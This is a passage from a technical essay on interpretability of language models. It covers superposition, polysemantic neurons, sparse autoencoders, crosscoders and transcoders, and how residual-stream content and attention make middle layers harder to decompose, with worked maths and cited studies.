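The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two is −0.5. If features are never negative, the readings come out as follows.

| Feature values | Activation $h$ | Dot products | After a ReLU |
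|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the interference is negative, so a ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. When two are active, the ReLU removes the false −1 for the third feature but leaves the other two at half their true strength. Doubling every reading would fix this, but a feature active alone would then read at twice its true strength. When all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active.

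A slower decoder can do better by searching for the smallest set of features that add up to $h$ with positive strengths. For the second row it finds features 1 and 2, each at strength 1, which is correct. The activation therefore contained enough information to recover the right values, but the quick readout failed to do so. The search becomes unreliable once all three features can be active together, because the values 2, 1, 1 produce the same activation as 1, 0, 0.

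No other arrangement of three directions in a plane has less overlap in total. The squared overlaps of any $d$ directions of length 1 satisfy

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m},$$

which for $d = 3$ and $m = 2$ is $3 \times 1 / 2 = 1.5$. The example has six ordered pairs with a squared overlap of 0.25 each, so it comes to exactly 1.5.

The bound comes from the $d \times d$ table of dot products between the directions. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to $d$. At most $m$ of them can be nonzero, because the directions span only $m$ dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when those $m$ eigenvalues all equal $d/m$, so it is at least $d^2/m$. The squared entries of the table have the same sum. Subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal shows that the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$.

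### Why sparsity matters

The bound grows quickly with the number of features. For an estimate, suppose the features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream correspond to the 16,384 latents of one of its dictionaries. Their squared overlaps in 2,304 dimensions would total at least 100,000, or about 6.1 per feature. If every feature were active at a strength of about 1, the interference would outweigh the signal in the readings.

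On a typical token, however, only about 100 latents are active. If the overlaps are as small and even as the bound allows, and the other 99 contributions add up like random noise, the typical interference is

$$\sqrt{99 \times \frac{6.11}{16{,}383}} \approx 0.19,$$

compared with a signal of 1. A million features would raise this only to 0.21. As a rule of thumb, interference is about $\sqrt{k/m}$, where $k$ is the number of features active on the same token. The total number of features hardly matters. The estimate is optimistic, since features in real text often occur together and their contributions may not cancel.

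Shi and colleagues give an even smaller case that shows why the decoder matters too. Two features share one dimension in opposite directions, so $h = f_1 - f_2$, and each is present with probability $p$. A ReLU readout errs only when both are present. The share of each feature's variance that it recovers is

$$1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

or 0.89 when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. The best linear readout recovers half the variance, however rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent.

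Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained toy networks that gave some features a dimension each, packed others into shared dimensions and dropped the rest, depending on how sparse and how important the features were. Features that rarely occur together can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, because they seldom interfere with each other.

The width a layer needs depends on how its features are read out. According to Shi and colleagues, one fixed linear readout that works for every combination of $k$ active features needs a width of nearly $k^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A decoder that searches for a sparse combination separately for each activation needs a width on the order of $k \log(d/k)$. With $k = 100$ and $d = 16{,}384$, these widths are about 10,000 and 510, and Gemma's 2,304 dimensions fall between them. The comparison is very rough because it omits the constants,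 but it suggests that a search might succeed at a layer where a fixed linear readout can't.

An SAE's encoder applies a single nonlinear step and does not search for the best combination of features. How well it works depends on the activation function and on which features tend to occur together.

Even the search works only if any two different sparse combinations produce clearly different activations. Random directions usually meet this condition in a wide enough space, but the three directions at 120 degrees do not. The decoder also needs the directions in advance, whereas an SAE has to learn them from samples, and accurate reconstruction alone does not show whether it has learned the right ones.

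### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons are the standard evidence for superposition. Bricken and colleagues cite one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. But neurons can also be polysemantic in a network without superposition.

Take a layer with two neurons and two features, and give each feature a neuron of its own, so that $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

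$$w_1 = (0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad w_2 = (-0.71,\ 0.71).$$

The first neuron's activation is now $0.71(f_1 - f_2)$ and the second's is $0.71(f_1 + f_2)$. Both neurons respond to both features, so each looks mixed on its own. But the feature directions are still at right angles, so the dot product of $h$ with $w_1$ is exactly $f_1$, with no interference from $f_2$.

The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others: features that the network represents nonlinearly, and compositional representations that have no separate features. Shi and colleagues describe another route, from 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues. Even when a network has enough neurons for every feature, its random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and training that encourages sparse activations can keep them there.

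Features that are rotated relative to the neuron axes are not a problem for an SAE, because it can learn directions that don't align with those axes. Rotated features are also expected in the residual stream, where no axis has a special role. A neuron or coordinate that mixes several features is therefore only weak evidence that the layer will be hard to decompose.

### Where superposition should be worst

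The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so $m$ cannot explain a difference between early and middle layers. By the rule of thumb above, interference can only grow with depth if more features are active at once or if the active ones overlap more. *Your SAE looks solved* provides some evidence that more are active, with estimates for Pythia-410M of 107 latents at layer 4 of 24 and 188 at layer 12. If those counts tracked the number of active features, interference in that model's 1,024 dimensions would rise from about 0.32 to 0.43. That could make the middle layers harder than the early ones, but it doesn't explain why the layers after the middle would be easier.

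For MLP neurons, the best-known evidence on depth points the other way. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes on the neurons of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use only a few neurons, sometimes just one, to predict whether the text had a given property. The researchers tested more than 100 properties.

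In the early layers, they looked for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly when tested against phrases that shared one of the two words. On a much larger body of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. These phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so adding up the activations of three neurons from one early layer separated "social security" almost completely from every other word pair in the data.

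Superposition causes little interference here because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. At most one of these features is therefore active at a time, however many phrases the model represents.

A property such as "this text is French" holds for a whole passage and can coexist with many other properties. Gurnee and colleagues guessed that models would dedicate a whole neuron to each such property. The context neurons described earlier, which they found mainly in the middle layers, fit this guess. One neuron in layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia-1B fires on the word "return" only when it appears in code written in Go. Switching off such a neuron barely changed the model's predictions in other contexts.

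Gurnee and colleagues also looked for superposition in the weights. In an idealised network that packs many features into a few neurons, the neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases. The negative bias keeps a neuron inactive when the input contains only interference. They multiplied each neuron's bias by the size of its input weights and found that the early layers stood out in every model. They concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

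If that is right, it is hard to attribute the trouble in the middle layers to superposition among neurons. But the weight measure is indirect, and the probes could only find neurons for properties that someone had thought to test. A few clean context neurons don't show what the thousands of other neurons in the middle layers do. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to prove a neuron has only one meaning. Their French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire in code comments. A random sample of text could miss a rare second meaning. All seven models also come from one family and were trained on the same data.

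### The dispute over clean neurons

In the autumn of 2026 several researchers went further and argued that most neurons, at any depth, are fairly clean. One of them, Cammarata, had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that nobody seems to have published a second circuit of the same kind.

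The more important evidence comes from a retrained InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a version with newer architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, smaller networks should combine unrelated things in the same neuron. Cammarata reports that their neurons instead cover broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is about the clearest test of the two explanations anyone has proposed, but it concerns an image model.

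For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Counting poles separately raises the share with one main job, since a neuron with one job for each sign counts as two single-job poles. Cammarata acknowledges that the share also depends on depth and on how many weak activations one includes.

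Cammarata thinks much of what remains arises when a neuron that detects one meaning comes to detect neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Some middle-layer latents may look mixed for a similar reason. If so, analysts would be calling the meanings "unrelated" because they don't know how those meanings are connected.

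In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes", or distinct functions. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The study also includes baselines with random directions, because the neuron axes are special only if arbitrary directions give less tidy results.

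Tigges and colleagues' written descriptions of neurons predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, though the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. A language model also used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token. For strong activations, the simulation undid 73% of the damage that could be undone after switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

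Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write instead of what makes them fire. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a neuron that served two unrelated features would have to write for both whenever it fired for either. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts in what a neuron added in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

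One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds the token "John" both for a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for the fourth Gospel's author. A description based only on the inputs would miss this shared output, and the neuron would look like a textbook mixture. The 1% figure depends on the Jacobian lens, their method for putting an output vector into words, so a concept that the lens cannot express would go uncounted.

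Neurons also work reasonably well in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAEs do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

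The most detailed reply concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number needed also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models.

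inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token, out of their count. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%, so the model is still quite sparse.

The router may explain some of the apparent cleanness of an expert's neurons. They receive only the tokens the router sends them, which narrows what they can respond to. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with a simple clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not repeated this test on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the current token.

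Another objection is about data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on, since people want to interpret models largely to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing the descriptions on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, glitch tokens, system prompts and jailbreaks. This is a fair request, because if a neuron has a rare second meaning, such text is a likely place to find it.

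On balance, the evidence suggests that neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers believed in 2023, at least when they fire strongly. It doesn't rule out superposition, and it shows little about the effect of depth, because the main figures of 90%, 2.9% and 1% don't separate middle layers from the rest.

### Clean neurons can add up to a crowded stream

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the residual stream could still be hard to decompose, because a dictionary trained on the stream receives only the sum of what the neurons write. The ambiguity is the same as in the toy case of French legal text. Suppose one neuron fires only on French text, a second only on legal text, and a third only on contracts, and the third writes in a direction halfway between the other two. The same sum can then come from the first two together or from the third alone.

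Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects real models to look roughly like this, with compression in the residual stream and little or none among the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, since the effort of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which yields fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. This is more an informed expectation than a finding, but it would explain why the 2026 studies found clean neurons even though the residual stream still needs a dictionary.

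The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives direct evidence of interference in the residual stream of a very small model. It studies a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and uses a transcoder to replace the MLP with 4,096 more interpretable units. Multiplying out the matrices gives the strength with which each token or unit pushes each possible output through the stream. This turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million explicit connections.

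Many of these connections make no sense. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model can still work with this connection because other connections outweigh it. Removing the least effective 70% of connections increased the loss by only 0.01, while removing 85% increased it by 0.1. The units at both ends of a bad connection can be easy to interpret, because the interference comes from squeezing so many connections through 256 dimensions. The model has only one layer, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how it changes with depth.

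Gemma 3 27B, a larger model, has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. If its 286,000 neurons per token are spread evenly, each layer contributes about 4,600 of them, and the stream halfway through the model contains the outputs of more than 140,000. Many of those neurons may write similar vectors, so the number of distinct features could be far smaller. But no decoder could recover 140,000 separate contributions from 5,376 numbers. A dictionary that describes the same activation with 100 latents must use each latent to represent the combined output of many neurons, and whether that latent has a single meaning depends on which outputs the dictionary groups together.

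## How the residual stream carries earlier layers' content into the middle

Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever layer 3 writes is still part of the sum at layer 12, unless a layer in between writes something that cancels it. A dictionary trained at layer 12 has to describe this older content along with what nearby layers have just added, and some of the newer content may be unfinished. A middle layer could therefore look entangled even if every completed feature had its own clean direction.

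### Old, new and unfinished content

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give a hypothetical example of this duplication. Two features stay in the stream for five consecutive layers. In the third and fourth layers, the MLPs combine them into a third feature, which then stays too. Separate dictionaries at the five layers need five latents for each original feature and three for the new one, so 13 latents describe three features. Most links between those latents only show that a feature at one layer is still there at the next.

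Old and new content also compete within a single dictionary, because the training loss measures squared error regardless of where the content came from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of the variance at layer 12 is predictable from layer 6 and the other 10% is new. A dictionary that explains 85% of the variance leaves out 15%, which could include everything new. An analyst using this dictionary might then learn nothing about what layers 7 to 12 contributed, despite the respectable score. The score would be the same if the missing 15% were all old content.

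Unfinished features cause a different problem. In another invented example, the model builds features A and B over two layers. For A, layer 11 writes $(1, 0)$ and layer 12 adds $(0, 1)$, which gives $(1, 1)$. For B, layer 11 also writes $(1, 0)$, but layer 12 adds $(0, -1)$, which gives $(1, -1)$. After layer 12 the two directions are at right angles, and a dictionary can easily give each its own latent. After layer 11 they are identical in these two dimensions, so a latent for $(1, 0)$ fires on both kinds of text. It looks mixed in sense (a), although the dictionary has described the vector correctly. (Layer 12 can still tell A from B if the difference shows up elsewhere in the vector.)

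### One dictionary for every layer

If the residual stream carried content forward unchanged, a latent that was active at one layer should stay active at later layers for the same token. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) expected to see this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, where they trained a single SAE on residual stream vectors from every layer of a model. They treated each layer's vector as a separate training example, so a latent had the same direction at every layer. Most of the transformers they studied were Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their main dictionaries had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, and TopK kept 32 latents active per vector.

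The dictionaries worked about as well as ones trained on single layers. In the Pythia models, they left 8 to 11% of the variance unexplained and raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.57.

To see where a latent was active, Lawson and colleagues turned its strengths on one token into a distribution over layers. If $f_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the strength of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the share at that layer is

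$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} f_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

The variance of this distribution is zero when the latent fires at only one layer. Pooling tokens can increase the variance. For example, if a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and, equally strongly, only at layer 9 on another, its variance is zero on each token but 9 over the two together.

Over 10 million tokens, individual latents were active at many layers. The variance in the layer at which a single latent was active averaged 54 to 88% of the variance for all latents combined. On a single token, this variance was only about 1 to 10% of the latent's variance over all the tokens. For a given token, a latent was often active at just one layer, which differed from token to token.

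This is odd, because the vectors themselves change fairly little from one layer to the next, and less in larger models. One possible reason is that only 32 latents can be active at once. The vectors get longer with depth, so a contribution of fixed size becomes a smaller part of the total and can drop out of the top 32 even though it is still in the stream. Another possible reason is that a feature's direction may change from layer to layer.

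Lawson and colleagues tested the second possibility, that directions change between layers, with the tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's vectors into coordinates closer to the last layer's. With the lens, latents were active at somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern remained. Changing directions therefore seem to be part of the explanation, at least as far as the tuned lens can correct for them.

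### Crosscoders and changing directions

A crosscoder lets a latent keep its identity when its direction changes. It reads all the layers at once and gives each latent one strength per token, but a separate direction for each layer:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h_{\ell} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_{\ell} = b^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d^{\ell}_i .$$

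The length of $d^{\ell}_i$ shows how strongly latent $i$ is present at layer $\ell$. The sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of these lengths, so every layer a latent helps to reconstruct adds to its penalty.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which is good evidence that the separate dictionaries repeat each other. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

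Most of the crosscoder's latents peaked at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, and many had a substantial presence at most or all layers. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would produce, but they still drifted considerably, even where the latent remained strong. In a separate crosscoder, trained on the residual stream just before an MLP and on that MLP's output, latents present in both places often had quite different directions in each. The drift may therefore occur because MLPs pass on many features in a new direction without changing their meaning.

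This helps explain the multi-layer SAE result. When a feature's direction changes across layers, a dictionary with fixed directions has to represent it with different latents, whereas a crosscoder can keep using the same one. An analyst who compares separate dictionaries at layers 10 and 12 could also see two latents with different directions and not realize that they represent the same feature.

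A latent whose strength rises over several layers is harder to interpret. One layer may have produced the feature and the next layers amplified it, or several layers may have formed it jointly, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. They argue that joint formation is fairly natural in a transformer because neighbouring layers read nearly the same stream and their outputs add up. Two such layers can act almost like halves of one wider layer, especially if the model has more layers than the computation has steps.

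The rising strengths could mean that later layers amplify what earlier layers wrote or that the layers work in parallel, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Intervening on the model could help distinguish the two. Deleting layer 11's contribution should also remove layer 12's if layer 12 amplifies what layer 11 wrote, but not if they work in parallel.

### What happens between neighbouring layers

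In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) looked for the same features in separately trained dictionaries. They used Bloom's dictionaries for the 12-layer GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents per layer, and compared each latent with every latent in the next layer over 10 million tokens.

Some latents clearly persist across layers. A chain of latents for panic runs through layers 0 to 5, each with a correlation of at least 0.96 with its match in the next layer. GPT-3.5's descriptions of them vary much more than the latents do. It describes the one at layer 2 as "instances of the word 'panic'" and the one at layer 4 as about urgency or crisis, so a reader comparing only the descriptions would conclude that the meaning had changed.

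Other latents look like combinations of earlier ones. At layer 2, a latent for Estonia almost never fires unless two layer 1 latents also fire, one for places in the Baltic region and one mainly for place names. A layer 1 latent for the word "Life" fires almost every time either of two narrower layer 0 latents does. These correlations resemble AND and OR gates, but they were only weakly related to the causal effects Balcells and colleagues measured by switching off the earlier latents.

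If two latents count as a match only when their correlation is at least 0.95, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and up to 80% do in later layers. This threshold is strict, and some of the turnover probably comes from training, since two dictionaries for the same layer can also differ.

Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the missing features were still in the stream but absent from the next dictionary. If so, the next layer's reconstruction error should grow along the old latent's direction whenever the old latent fires. They found no sign of this and suggest that the features may have split or merged. But they checked only along the old direction, so they could have missed a feature that had turned to a new one.

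### Applying a dictionary to the wrong layer

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) took the dictionary trained on the vector that enters layer 8 of GPT-2 small and applied it unchanged to other layers on the same 65,024 tokens.

| Layer (of 12, counted from 0) | Variance unexplained | Nested pairs of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
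| 8 (its own layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

One layer away, the dictionary still explains 70 to 75% of the variance, so neighbouring layers have a lot in common. Two layers later, it does worse than always predicting the average vector.

The last column counts pairs in which one latent fires only when the other does. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary under a standard sparse loss has no such pairs, and found none at layer 8 among about 3,700 frequently active latents. They appear at other layers because some latents there fire on most or all tokens. One latent fires on 6 to 38% of the tokens in the first 40 positions of a passage at layer 8, but on all of them at layer 6. Another fires on 1 to 3% of tokens at layer 8 and 84 to 99% at layer 10. An analyst who saw the first latent only at layer 6, or the second only at layer 10, would call it too mixed to interpret.

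The figure of 1.38 probably exaggerates how much the content changes. The error along its largest direction has a standard deviation of 66 at layer 10, compared with about 3 at layer 8, so a few directions may account for much of the failure. The test also doesn't distinguish lost content from content that has changed direction or size. Lawson and colleagues trained a single dictionary on all layers of GPT-2 small, and it left only 9% of the variance unexplained, so one set of directions can describe the whole model if training includes every layer. The layer 8 dictionary, by contrast, is specialised to the mixture of old and new content at that layer.

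### Training only on what is new

If old content takes up too much of a dictionary, an obvious remedy is to subtract it first. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, do this with a linear map plus an offset. For two selected layers $a$ and $b$, with $a$ earlier, they fit the map that best predicts the later vector from the earlier one and train the dictionary on the remainder:

$$r_b = h_b - (A\,h_a + c).$$

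The experiments used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, and layers spaced four, six or eight apart in the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents. In both models the map explained a large fraction of the later layer's variance (its R-squared). In Gemma the average R-squared fell as the gap between layers widened, as expected if layers gradually replace the stream's content.

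A high R-squared can overstate how much earlier content persists, because newly written content that correlates with old content also counts as predictable. And if one direction holds most of the variance, as in the middle of Pythia-410M, predicting that direction well is enough for a high score.

To reconstruct a later layer, Poduval and colleagues pass the earlier layer's reconstruction through the map and add the new dictionary's output. On Pythia-1.4B, these reconstructions explained 78 to 86% of the variance, depending on how many latents were active, compared with 82 to 90% for ordinary dictionaries. But they harmed the model's predictions less than ordinary dictionaries did when each dictionary received the original activations. With 320 active latents per layer, replacing all four layers raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398.

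In actual use, each replacement changes the input to the next dictionary. Under these conditions, ordinary dictionaries did better with very few active latents, but the new method did better with 160. In Gemma, the new method roughly halved the increase in loss, to between 0.74 and 1.09, which is still large.

Part of the advantage may come from chaining the reconstructions. The reconstruction of layer 18 in Pythia draws on the active latents of all four dictionaries, while a reconstruction from an ordinary dictionary draws only on that dictionary's own. The total number of active latents is the same, but the reconstructions of the last layers draw on more of them.

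The latents themselves changed only modestly. Poduval and colleagues measured redundancy by how closely each latent's direction matched its nearest neighbour's. With 80 active latents, where the gap was largest, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.222 to 0.189. With 40 active latents, the best five predicted text categories with 87.9% accuracy, up from 84.9%. But the ordinary dictionaries usually did better in a test that involved removing a misleading attribute without harming the useful signal. None of these tests measures whether a latent has a single meaning, so they don't show that old content caused mixed latents.

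The new dictionaries also differ in what their latents mean, since a latent active at layer 12 describes something that the prediction from layer 6 missed. If the text has been in French since the first token, "French" could be missing from the list of active latents even though the model still represents and uses it.

### Describing what each layer adds

Transcoders avoid much of the content from earlier layers because they model an MLP's output, which is one of the terms added together in the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed them to make it easier to trace how one feature leads to another. A typical SAE latent combines so many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, that tracing its effect through an MLP is unmanageable. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider one in which few units are active at a time.

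There is some evidence that this gives better descriptions too. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path around the sparse units, had a lower loss increase and a higher average autointerpretability score than SAEs at all three dictionary sizes tested (32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents).

An ordinary transcoder still covers one layer, so a feature that five MLPs amplify in turn needs five latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to merge such chains. Each latent reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

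$$\hat{y}_{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a_k,$$

where $\hat{y}_{\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ and $a_k$ holds the strengths of the latents that read from layer $k$. The cost grows quickly with depth. With 17 MLPs there are $17 \times 18 / 2 = 153$ blocks of output weights, compared with 17 for separate transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder. The altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which made it harder than a test on ordinary text.

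The analysis of a single prompt adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as "error nodes", and traces how influence flows from the input tokens to the output. The replacement score is the share of this flow, weighted by strength, that passes only through latents. It was 0.37 with separate transcoders and 0.61 with the cross-layer version, which also shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

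The remaining 0.39 is influence that passes through at least one error node. The analyst can see that something at the error node's layer and token mattered, but has no description of it. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so the score leaves out how the model computes where to move information between tokens.

The 0.61 may also be wrong. Suppose layer 5 produces an intermediate result and layer 12 uses it to produce a second one. A cross-layer latent that reads at layer 5 could write the second result straight into layer 12's output. The reconstruction would be accurate, but the shorter path would leave out a step that the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the model. They test their graphs by perturbing latents and checking the effects, which mostly agree with the graphs. The risk of missing a step is serious for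 middle layers, because intermediate results are much of what an analyst hopes to find there.

Researchers can now make these comparisons on an open model. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* includes crosscoders trained on four layers of the residual stream and cross-layer transcoders for the whole model, as well as ordinary dictionaries for each layer.

### Middle layers compared with late ones

If content only accumulated in the residual stream, each layer would be harder to describe than the one before. The layer-by-layer scores fit this fairly well, since the clear weak points were late in the model. For the middle layers to be the hardest to describe, later layers would have to remove or finish much of what the middle layers hold.

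Balcells and colleagues interpret the higher turnover in GPT-2 small's later layers as a possible sign that the model builds features for later use and then drops them. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) took dictionaries from several layers of a model and applied them to layers throughout its depth. Those from layers 10 and 15 responded mainly near their own layers, while one from layer 30 responded more broadly across the upper layers. Latents from layers 0 and 2 faded in the layers that followed and partly returned near the output.

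Late layers look unstable in one result and stable in the other. The methods differ enough to explain this, because matching latents between two dictionaries at a correlation of 0.95 is a much stricter test than checking whether one dictionary still responds. Both results are compatible with middle-layer content being fairly short-lived.

Partly built features would better explain why the middle layers in particular look entangled. They should be most common there, because early layers have had little time to start a long computation and the model must finish whatever it needs for the next token by the last layer. If a latent at layer 12 looks mixed because of partly built features, it should separate into cleaner latents a few layers later, and a crosscoder should show those latents gaining strength over the same layers. If the dictionary has instead lumped together older content, the same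 mixture could already appear at layer 8 or 10.

The closest example so far of a later layer completing a half-built feature comes from Balcells and colleagues, and involves early layers. In GPT-2 small, a latent at layer 2 fires on the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 fires only on evidence in court. But a latent for "evidence" in general is already meaningful, so the change may be ordinary specialisation rather than completion.

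## How attention puts other tokens' information at one position

Much of the information that builds up in the residual stream at a word comes from other words through attention, so by the middle layers the vector describes the surrounding text as well as the word itself. This is sense (d) of "entangled". It is easy to mistake for sense (a), mixed latents, because a latent that tracks context can fire on unrelated words.

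### What one attention head does

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel (GPT-2 small has 12 per layer). At each position $s$, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query $q_s$, a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. To update position $t$, it compares the query at $t$ with the key at every position up to $t$ and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

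$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The head then adds up the values in these proportions, and a matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s .$$

In the phrase "the river bank", the head at "bank" might give the three words scores of 0, 3 and 1 (invented numbers). Their exponentials are 1, 20.1 and 2.7, which normalize to weights of 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11. Most of what the head adds at "bank" therefore comes from the vector at "river". The stream at that position also keeps its information about "bank", because the head's output is added to what is already there.

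An attention head copies only a small part of an earlier token's vector. In GPT-2 small, for example, each head's value vector has 64 dimensions, while the residual stream has 768. The head may also write that part in a new direction, so the information about "river" copied to "bank" may be represented differently from "river" at its own position. A dictionary may then need one latent for "this word is river" and another for "river came just before".

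A head in layer 2 that reads the vector at "bank" also picks up whatever layer 1 added there, so information can reach a position through a chain of intermediate words.

### One sentence at three depths

The table below follows two positions in the text "The river bank had collapsed, so the farmer moved his". It is an illustration, not a measurement from a real model.

| Depth | Vector at "bank" | Vector at "his" |
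|---|---|---|
| Early layers | The word "bank", just after "river" | The word "his", a possessive |
| Middle layers | The edge of a river, not a lender | Something the farmer owns; farming; a reaction to damage |
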